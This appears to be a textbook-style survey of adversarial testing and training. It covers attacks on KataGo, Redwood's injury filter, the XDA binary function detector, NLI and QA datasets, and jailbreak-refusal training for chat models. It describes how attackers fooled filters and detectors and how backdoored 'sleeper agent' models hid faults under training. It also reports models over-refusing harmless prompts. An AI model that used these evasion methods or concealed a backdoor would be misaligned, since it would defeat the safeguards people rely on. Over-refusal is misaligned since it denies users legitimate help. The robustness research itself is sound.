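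Kohli and colleagues describe two ways to search for situations where an agent fails. The first changes the situation, runs the agent and keeps the changes that lower its expected reward. This method requires no gradient. The second trains another network on earlier runs to predict where the agent will fail, and concentrates the tests on those situations.

A good agent fails so rarely that a predictor has little to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) therefore trains the predictor on how related but less robust agents fail, partly using data already collected during training. This accounts for the speed-up over random testing mentioned earlier, which the researchers measured in simulated driving and simulated humanoid control.

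The method also estimates how often the agent would fail in normal use, even though the tests deliberately favour bad situations. The usual way to do this is to give each failure less weight the more the tester has favoured that situation. Suppose one starting position in 100,000 is risky and the agent fails from half of those. Random testing would need about 200,000 runs to produce one failure. A tester who picks risky positions half the time sees a failure in one run out of four. Risky positions are then 50,000 times as common as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000. The estimated failure rate is 0.25/50,000, or one in 200,000, which matches the true rate.

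If the designers then add the bad mazes to an agent's training, the agent may learn to navigate simple mazes in general or only those layouts. The most detailed experiments on this kind of question used the board game Go.

### Two attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which gave it a chance to find and fix its own weaknesses.

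In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second network, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

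The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early, so the adversary could end the game by passing too. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, KataGo got no points for the territory around the stray stones. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, so this failure depends on a detail of the stated specification. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

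Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the attack against the protected version, a new adversary exploited a much more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

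This cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take KataGo more than an hour per move. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is exploiting a specific weakness instead of playing better Go. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

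### KataGo after retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. Because KataGo is harder to beat when it searches more, the adversary recovered more than the rise from 0% to 47% suggests.

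KataGo's training continued, with more positions that online players had found, until a few tenths of a percent of its games started from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later versions. These are the best cyclic attacks on each version at 4,096 visits, with total training costs in GPU-days:

| KataGo version | Training against the attack | Cost of KataGo | Cost of the adversary | Adversary's wins |
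|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 21,681 | 2,223 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 25,888 | 3,378 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 33,482 | 4,476 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 41,511 | 3,671 | 75% |

By these estimates, training the first adversary took about 10% as much compute as training KataGo, while Wang and colleagues had put it at 14%. They also thought that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute, but the table shows no sign of that so far. The adversaries were trained differently, so the rise from 47% to 75% may reflect better attacks instead of a weaker KataGo. Every win rate is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

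The totals also overstate the compute needed for the last attack, because the May 2024 adversary started from the May 2023 one and took only 293 more GPU-days. KataGo used about 8,000 GPU-days between December 2023 and May 2024, although nearly all of that went into ordinary play. The new adversary builds larger, longer rings, and it still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. They started one adversary from an early stage of the original attack, before it had learned to exploit rings, and trained it against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 at which KataGo becomes superhuman, and its training took 6% as much compute as KataGo's. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier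 board position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, but KataGo still gives the stones away.

The gift attack works less well when KataGo searches more. Still, it shows that the starting point for training an adversary affects which failures the adversary finds. If every new adversary had started from the cyclic one, the researchers might have concluded that KataGo had only one serious weakness left.

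### Nine rounds and a different architecture

KataGo's developers wanted to keep it strong in ordinary games, so they used few adversarial positions. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness priority in a second defence. They started from the June 2022 network and alternated between two kinds of training for nine rounds:

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops improving.
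2. Train the adversary against the improved KataGo, until it wins most games or uses up its compute budget.

Each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits, and also beat all the earlier adversaries. But it rarely reached 100%, even though those adversaries play very poor Go. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

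All of these adversaries used rings, varying the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. Humans find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, because a player can capture the small group inside the ring before the opponent finishes capturing the ring itself. KataGo had played large numbers of games in which this defense mattered, but it still did not learn a rule that covered the next variation.

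The ninth adversary had learned from the eight before it, an advantage an outside attacker would not have. For a fairer test, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary on the final KataGo without access to the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits and took 1,401 GPU-days to train. That is about a fifth of the compute the defence had added to KataGo's training, which is a more informative comparison than its 5% share of the total. At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games and stopped improving. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to exploit, but mainly when it had plenty of time to search.

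They also made it weaker. The June 2022 version beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues point out that a perfect Go player would be both strong and unexploitable, so Go has no fundamental conflict between accuracy and robustness. The loss of strength must therefore come from this way of training.

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network instead of its training games. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. They therefore trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play, and estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512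 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The usual comparison of training compute looks very different here, because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training and the adversary had 2,632 in total. The adversary's extra training against the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, still less than the transformer's own training. The result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning. They also cite a concurrent study of ResTNet, a hybrid of the two architectures. ResTNet was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still vulnerable.

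### A filter for violent text

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the same procedure with people as the attackers, much as other groups had done with question-answering data. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model continues a three-sentence story excerpt with one sentence, and a classifier is meant to reject any continuation in which a character is injured. The aim was a classifier that would not accept even one such continuation in use.

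The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 excerpts and continuations, then added failures from three rounds of attack:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would rate as less than 5% likely to be one.
- GPT-3, a large language model, paraphrased such examples, which added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote text with the help of a tool, which added 4,904. The tool highlighted the words that affected the score most and listed replacements in order of how far they would lower it.

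Other contractors labelled all the new examples, some of which turned out to be harmless. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed an equal number of original examples each time, so all the classifiers trained on the same amount of data.

| | Before the attack data | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
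| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The contractors' attack times are evidence of some general improvement, because the contractors could invent new attacks against the final classifier. Examples that fooled it also fooled the earlier classifiers nearly as often, so most of its failures had been there from the start and retraining had not removed them.

The ordinary test found only two misses, too few to detect even a halving or doubling of the failure rate. The low rate also came more from a strict threshold than from adversarial training. The final classifier rejected any text that it rated as more than 0.18% likely to contain an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of harmless text. Human raters judged the filtered stories nearly as good as unfiltered ones, but so many rejections might be a problem in a task with fewer acceptable answers.

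The team later came to view the project more negatively. They had hoped to build a system that never let an injury through, and wrote that they had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate or eliminated blatant failures, and they regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. One of them used the tool to produce, in about 40 minutes, a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%, low enough for the passage to be accepted.

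Further tests suggested that the classifier had learned almost nothing from the attacks. With a threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples, most of which people had labelled as injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the contractors' style and becoming more likely to reject text written in it. The contractors had also tended to write borderline cases and reuse simple tactics. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples.

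The study is a weak test of whether adversarial training can work, because the classifier was small and had not properly fitted the failures before the attackers returned. The team said they had not shown that adversarial training doesn't work, since a larger model, more frequent retraining and more blatant examples might have produced better results.

### Finding functions in compiled programs

A function is a self-contained block of code. When a compiler turns source code into machine instructions, it can discard the information that shows where each function begins and ends, and people who analyse malware have to recover it. XDA, a neural network adapted from language models, labels each byte of a program as the start of a function, the end of one or neither. The F1 score measures its accuracy by combining the share of reported boundaries that are real with the share of real boundaries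 that XDA reports, and a perfect score is 1.

In *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection* (2023), Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues attacked XDA without using its weights or gradients. They compiled thousands of programs, noted which byte sequences XDA misclassified most often and inserted those sequences into other programs, in places where the processor would never execute them. The altered programs work as before, so the true function boundaries stay the same. In one altered program, XDA found only 36 of 145 functions.

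They then retrained XDA on programs in which a randomly chosen four-byte attack sequence followed each function. As a control, they trained another version on programs with harmless filler in the same places. The ordinary programs in this test were compiled with protection against hijacking, and were the hardest ordinary set for every system in the study.

| Training data | Attacked programs | Ordinary programs |
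|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 0.198 | 0.924 |
| With harmless filler added | 0.338 | 0.935 |
| With attack sequences also added | 0.938 | 0.810 |

The filler slightly improved both scores, so the attack sequences account for the whole drop on ordinary programs. These sequences probably resemble real function boundaries. If so, a network that learns to ignore them will sometimes get real boundaries wrong.

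A new search for four-byte sequences reduced the retrained network's score to 0.488, and attacks with three and eight bytes reduced it to 0.427 and 0.430. All three scores are higher than the original 0.198, so retraining may have given XDA some protection against new sequences, but nobody reported how the network performed against three- and eight-byte attacks before retraining. The second round of attacks was little harder than the first for an attacker with a working search program.

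Bundt and colleagues got better results on ordinary programs by adding programs from newer compilers to the training data, which raised the score from 0.865 to 0.923. The attack sequences barely affected IDA Pro, a conventional analysis program that doesn't use a neural network for this task. Bundt and colleagues conclude that networks such as XDA learn typical patterns of bytes instead of what the code does, and that training on more examples of misleading patterns will not fix this.

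### What counts as success

The studies define failure differently, and they measure different things.

| System | The attacker succeeds by | Source of the true answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's agents | Finding a situation in which the agent fails | The simulator | Failure rate and time to find a failure |
| KataGo | Winning the game | The rules of Go | Win rate, training cost and amount of search |
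| Injury filter | Writing an injury that the filter accepts | Two or three contractors | Minutes per failure |
| XDA | Hiding or faking function boundaries | The compiler's records | Average F1 score |

A defence can do well on one measure and badly on another. Redwood's filter took twice as long to break, which might be useful if the aim were only to put off casual attackers. But the project counts a single failure as a catastrophe, and breaking the filter still took only 26 minutes of a contractor's time. XDA's score is an average over many programs, and under the new four-byte attack the scores for individual programs varied widely (standard deviation 0.317). An attacker who needs to hide one piece of malware can pick a sequence that works on it.

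Tseng and colleagues propose three standards, which they think could apply beyond Go. A system meets the first, human robustness, if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over, would reliably and deliberately do much better. None of the KataGo defences meets even this standard, because amateurs can easily avoid the losing moves. Redwood's filter doesn't meet it either, since almost anyone would notice the exploding eyes.

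The second standard is how much compute it takes to train a successful attacker. For a program that learns by self-play, this has a natural upper limit, because an attacker who uses as much compute as the defender can train an equal player and win half the games. The cyclic attacks need far less. The third standard is how quickly extra thinking time helps the system overcome an attack. On this standard, the nine-round version of KataGo does well against some adversaries and poorly against others.

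The main difficulty was that the failures used for training covered only a small part of what an attacker could do, and the models did not generalise from them to the rest. Wrong labels contributed very little, because the retraining games in Go had correct results and the labels in the other two cases were mostly right. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Building one would require a way to find attacks with less compute, because training the adversaries in the study's nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

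That ratio also suggests a more modest use for retraining. Defending against any one known attack takes little effort, so an operator who can see attacks as they happen could keep updating the model while the attackers are still learning. This doesn't protect a model that people can download and attack in private.

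## Language data written to make models fail

Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, but the smallest edit to a sentence usually adds, removes or replaces a whole word, which may preserve the meaning or reverse it. Text therefore has no natural ε (a radius within which everyone agrees that the right answer stays the same).

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from a dataset about the order of events: "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." A model has to decide which came first, the selection or the progression. They replace "once" with "before". The table shows this edit beside some other possible edits.

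| Edit | Words changed | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | The selection |
| "normal" becomes "typical" | 1 | The selection |
| "once" becomes "after" | 1 | The selection |
| "once" becomes "before" | 1 | The progression |
| "NASA chose Collins, and her career then took the usual course" | Nearly all | The selection |

A rule that the answer must stay the same after any one-word edit fails for the edit involving "before", which changes the right answer. The rule also doesn't cover the full rewrite, which has the same answer as the original. Changing the word limit can't fix both problems, so people have to judge whether an edit changes the right answer.

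### Small edits around one example

A writer who wants to make a model fail can watch its answers and keep rewriting until it gets one wrong. To build a contrast set, an expert instead makes small edits to ordinary test examples, without looking at any model, and these edits usually change the right answer. Contrast sets therefore mostly test for invariance errors, where a model keeps its answer even though the right answer has changed, whereas ordinary attacks are used to find sensitivity errors, where a model changes its answer even though the right answer is the same.

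Gardner and colleagues define the local decision boundary around an input x as the set of inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each paired with its true label. Experts judge the distance d themselves, choosing edits that seem small but meaningful. A contrast set is a sample of these inputs, and a model is consistent on the set if it gets x and all the edited versions right. The experts work without a model because edits aimed at one model would mostly reveal that model's quirks.

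Researchers who knew the data well, often because they had created it, built contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took one to three minutes. The researchers then tested a model that was at or near the best of its time on each dataset. These are five of the results:

| Dataset and task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
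| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: reasoning with numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows why consistency is worth measuring. The phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Assuming one such decision per sentence, the parser got exactly one of the two right in about 76% of pairs (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3). A parser that ignored the end of the sentence and always attached the phrase to the same word would get exactly one right in every pair. This parser scored 95.7% on a standard test, where three-word sequences such as "demanded talks with" are too rare to reveal this tendency.

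The edited examples might be harder than the originals, so the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, and none of them answered questions they had written. Their scores on the edited examples fell by only 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on a dataset about opposing opinions and 3.0 on one about cause and effect. On Quoref, which tests what pronouns and names refer to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1. Some of the model's drop on Quoref may therefore reflect harder questions.

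Contrast sets can also help locate a fault. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step but 47.3 when it changed the order of events. Questions in the original data usually follow the order of the passage, so a model could do well by assuming that order. The labels are correct, but the data leave a gap in the stated specification that questions in other orders would help fill. A good score is less informative because, like robust accuracy, it is only an upper bound, in this case on how well the model's boundary matches the true one.

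### Three rounds of writing to fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the other approach, with a model in the loop, to collect training data as well as tests. The task is natural language inference. A model reads a passage and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis definitely true, definitely false or neither. Each round worked like this:

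1. A paid worker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. If the model gives the right label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model gets it wrong, two other people check the label, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. The researchers add the new examples to the training data, train a stronger model and begin the next round.

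In the second round, the model disagreed with the writer on 16.6% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed a model error on only 8.1%. About half of the apparent failures were mislabelled or too ambiguous to count.

The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. The next table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, before and after training on them. SNLI and MNLI are ordinary test sets for the same task.

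| Test set | Ordinary training data | With all three rounds added |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54.0% | 73.8% |
| Round 2 | 24.2% | 48.9% |
| Round 3 | 22.4% | 44.4% |
| SNLI | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| MNLI, matched | 90.6% | 91.0% |

Guessing would score 33% on the adversarial tests. The starting scores for rounds 2 and 3 are lower because those tests contain only examples that a RoBERTa model had got wrong. Performance on ordinary data didn't suffer. In a separate comparison, Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, and accuracy on SNLI and MNLI stayed about the same.

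It is harder to tell how much of the gain reflects better reading. A RoBERTa trained on the same data but given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the model that also had the passages. Without the passages, it must have relied on patterns in the wording. Nie and colleagues conclude that the tests are very hard, but much of the improvement on these two rounds may also have come from learning how people phrase a hypothesis when they are trying to fool a model. Individual writing style can explain only a little of it, since the full model scored 49.7% on examples from workers who contributed nothing to the training data, compared with 53.7% overall.

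Tests from other researchers suggest that the extra data helped, but unevenly. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but made almost no difference on tests of negation or of misleading word overlap. The writers had often attacked the model's handling of numbers and quantities, which featured in 38% of the analysed first-round examples and 32% of the second-round ones.

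### A randomised comparison

Nie and colleagues had no comparison group writing ordinary examples under the same conditions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) included one in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned question writers to try to fool a BERT model, try to fool an ELECTRA model, or simply write questions. All three groups saw the same passages, from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and received the same base pay. Those trying to fool a model also earned 15 cents for each question it got wrong. The 741 writers produced about 150,000 questions.

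The researchers then built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions about each passage. The next table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions from each source.

| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the group trying to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
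| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the first two tests, whose creators had also used a model to make the questions hard, but worsened them on the other four. The losses were larger for a BERT model. On nine of twelve outside datasets, it did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, and on six of those nine the difference was more than ten points.

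This is partly because the bonus changed what people asked. In the development set, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The model was probably good at dates, so questions about them were less likely to earn the bonus. Of 100 ordinary questions sampled, 7 needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of 100 sampled at random from the adversarial group. A model trained on the adversarial questions therefore gets more of the kinds that were hard for BERT and fewer of the kinds people normally ask.

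The results in the middle column are usually better than those in the left one, so keeping only the successful questions made the training data worse. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Wrongly marked answers may also explain part of the difference. If writers mark the wrong answer for 5% of questions, the model will appear to fail on nearly all of these. If it appears to fail on a quarter of all questions, about a fifth of the "successful" ones are mistakes. The researchers had other workers check only about 20% of the questions and threw out everything by a writer who failed too many checks, so some mistakes probably remained.

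### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues used a single round with fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, asked whether adversarial writing helps over many rounds. To make this feasible, they shrank the inference task to ten passages and two labels, and collected 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds from each of three groups. One group had no model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, which took about a day. At least three other people checked each label.

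The test consisted of almost 1,000 hypotheses about the same passages. The researchers and five other specialists wrote them without a model, which makes the test fairer than one built the same way as the training data. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After that its benefit levelled off, while the adversarial data kept improving the model. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written to fool a continually updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the ordinary model. People averaged 93.2%.

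Retraining the model seems to have kept the writers from repeating themselves. Their hypotheses used more varied word pairs and grew more complex over the rounds, while those written against the fixed model stayed about equally complex. The correct labels were also harder to predict from the hypotheses alone, with a model scoring 69.7% on the final group's data compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data.

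Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, though Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value over the long run. The advantage also held for a newer model, ALBERT, but was smaller (85.8% compared with 83.1% for ordinary data). On two outside datasets, however, the models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started from.

### Where the extra data helped

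These results conflict less than they first appear to. In each study, performance improved on examples like those its writers had produced, or on the same passages. On less similar tests, the results ranged from a large gain in numerical reasoning to clear losses on trivia questions.

The proportion of adversarial data explains some of the difference. Nie and colleagues added theirs to a much larger ordinary collection, while Kaushik and colleagues used adversarial data alone in their main comparison. When they mixed in 23,100 questions from the original dataset, the disadvantage of the random adversarial questions shrank from 3.7 points to 1.3 on TriviaQA and from 7.9 to 5.4 on SearchQA. The number of rounds matters too, because one round against a fixed model encourages writers to repeat whatever works. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary data did better at first, which fits this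 explanation, but their flat results on outside datasets suggest that more rounds alone would not have fixed the losses.

The models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and are tiny compared with current language models, so their scores do not indicate how a current model would do. The comparisons between ways of collecting data are more likely to still hold. They suggest using adversarial examples as a supplement, checking every label, and testing on data written without a model in mind. The last step matters because a model may learn its attackers' style, as Redwood's classifier for violent text seems partly to have done.

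### Training chat models to refuse

Developers of chat models now use adversarial training mainly to make the models refuse harmful requests however users phrase them. The specification is that the model must not produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. It needs no ε, unlike the specification for image classifiers, which requires the answer to stay the same when the input changes slightly. But a model that refused everything would satisfy it, and the intended specification also requires the model to answer harmless requests. Any failure rate should therefore be reported with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

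*MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on the text with attacks on the numerical vectors that represent the words, and reports that the resulting models generalise well to a wide range of attacks. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found a kind of prompt for which this did not hold. They explain this through the min-max objective, in which training replaces an average over all the prompts people might write with an average over a small fixed collection. Searching thoroughly around each prompt in the collection does not help with prompts that are unlike any of them.

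Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate varied prompts for each harmful topic, then attacks the word vectors of those prompts as earlier methods do. They limited the number of attack steps but set no limit (ε) on the size of the changes to the vectors. These are the results for Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each reply was harmful. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

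| Extra training | Fails under a gradient-based attack | Fails on generated prompts | Fails under any of five attacks | Answers harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| *MixAT* | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The middle three rows are a real test of unseen prompts, and the models did badly. With the gradient-based attack alone, they would have seemed nearly safe. DAT's 32% is not comparable, because its training prompts came from the same generator as the test prompts. On the gradient-based attack, where it has no such advantage, DAT did about as well as the earlier methods.

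Hu and colleagues also prove that if the generator's prompts closely match real ones, the average worst-case loss on the two will be close. If the loss never exceeds M and the average mismatch, measured as a distance between probability distributions, is at most ε, the gap is at most 2Mε. Nobody can measure the mismatch in practice, because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. Experiments support the idea more directly. As the number of different training prompts per topic rose from 1 to 16, failures on generated prompts fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless prompts answered stayed at about 40%.

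All four kinds of adversarial training lowered that share by about 20 points. XSTest is deliberately difficult, so the loss in ordinary use is probably smaller. A model trained in *CHASE* (2026) answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless XSTest prompts. Its refusals were concentrated on stories, games and role-play, which are also common settings for attacks. The paper presents these refusals as a trade-off for the model's strength, but a model that refuses a harmless story because of its form has learned the wrong rule.

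Attack tests can also miss a fault that training has concealed. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the Sleeper Agents study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), adversarial training sometimes taught models to hide a planted fault instead of removing it.

### Harmful and harmless requests in the same form

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, tried to stop models from refusing requests because of their form. They put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven forms. The model learned to restate the plain request before answering or refusing. This resembles training on contrast sets, because the form stays the same while the right response changes.

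One method, WIFA-Boost, adds a second stage of training, which uses the harmful examples again and the harmless requests in their plain form. Another, A-GCRT, instead gives each version of a request a score, which is positive if the model is more likely to refuse and negative if it is more likely to answer, and adds two penalties based on these scores. One penalty is the variance of the scores across versions of the same request. The other pushes their average above a margin m for harmful requests and below −m for harmless ones.

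For example, suppose three versions of a harmless request score −6, −1 and +1, and m = 5. The model leans towards refusing the third version because of its form. The average is −2, so the variance penalty is (16 + 1 + 9)/3 = 8.7. Because the request is harmless, the average should be −5 or lower, and the margin penalty is the remaining distance, 5 − 2 = 3. The variance penalty alone could be zero even if the model wrongly refused all three versions, much as the second term of TRADES can spread a wrong answer throughout a ball. The margin penalty would penalize those refusals because it uses the label "harmless", which the variance penalty ignores.

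The researchers tested the models on 15 kinds of attack not used in training, and on two attacks optimised separately against each model. They took harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard, another set chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals.

| Model and training | Fails on 15 unseen kinds | Fails under the stronger optimised attack | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 48.3% | 64.0% | 25.7% |
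| Qwen2.5-7B, WIFA-Boost | 9.5% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, A-GCRT | 16.8% | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 31.9% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WIFA-Boost | 2.2% | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, A-GCRT | 2.9% | 8.0% | 38.9% |

This is much better evidence of generalisation than a test on familiar attacks. Failures on unseen kinds of attack fell by about two-thirds or more on both models. On a third model, Mistral-7B, they fell from 61.5% to about 17.5% with either method. However, WIFA-Boost also greatly increased unnecessary refusals. A-GCRT avoided that increase on Qwen, but on Mistral it raised unnecessary refusals by 12.4 points.

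Even the Qwen result depends on the test and the settings. On XSTest, A-GCRT raised Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts from 10.7% to 16.3%, while on Llama it lowered them slightly. Wu and colleagues tried several A-GCRT settings on Qwen, and only a margin of m = 5 brought refusals on OR-Bench-Hard below the original 25.7%. Halving the margin gave 29.3%, and doubling it gave 61.3%. They chose m = 5 before comparing the alternatives, so they didn't pick it for its score, but a setting this sensitive may not carry over to other models.

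Their controls also complicate the explanation. Training Qwen on harmful requests alone raised its refusal rate on harmless ones to 65.6%. If the form were the main problem, adding harmless requests in the same seven forms should have lowered that rate, but it rose to 76.0% without the restatement and 69.7% with it. The rate was 74.5% with only the variance penalty and 48.7% with only the margin penalty, so the low figure required both.

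The rate of remaining failures also varies widely between tests. On SORRY-Bench, which rewrites harmful requests in several ways, A-GCRT raised the share that Qwen refused from 22.1% to 46.7%, which left more than half unrefused.
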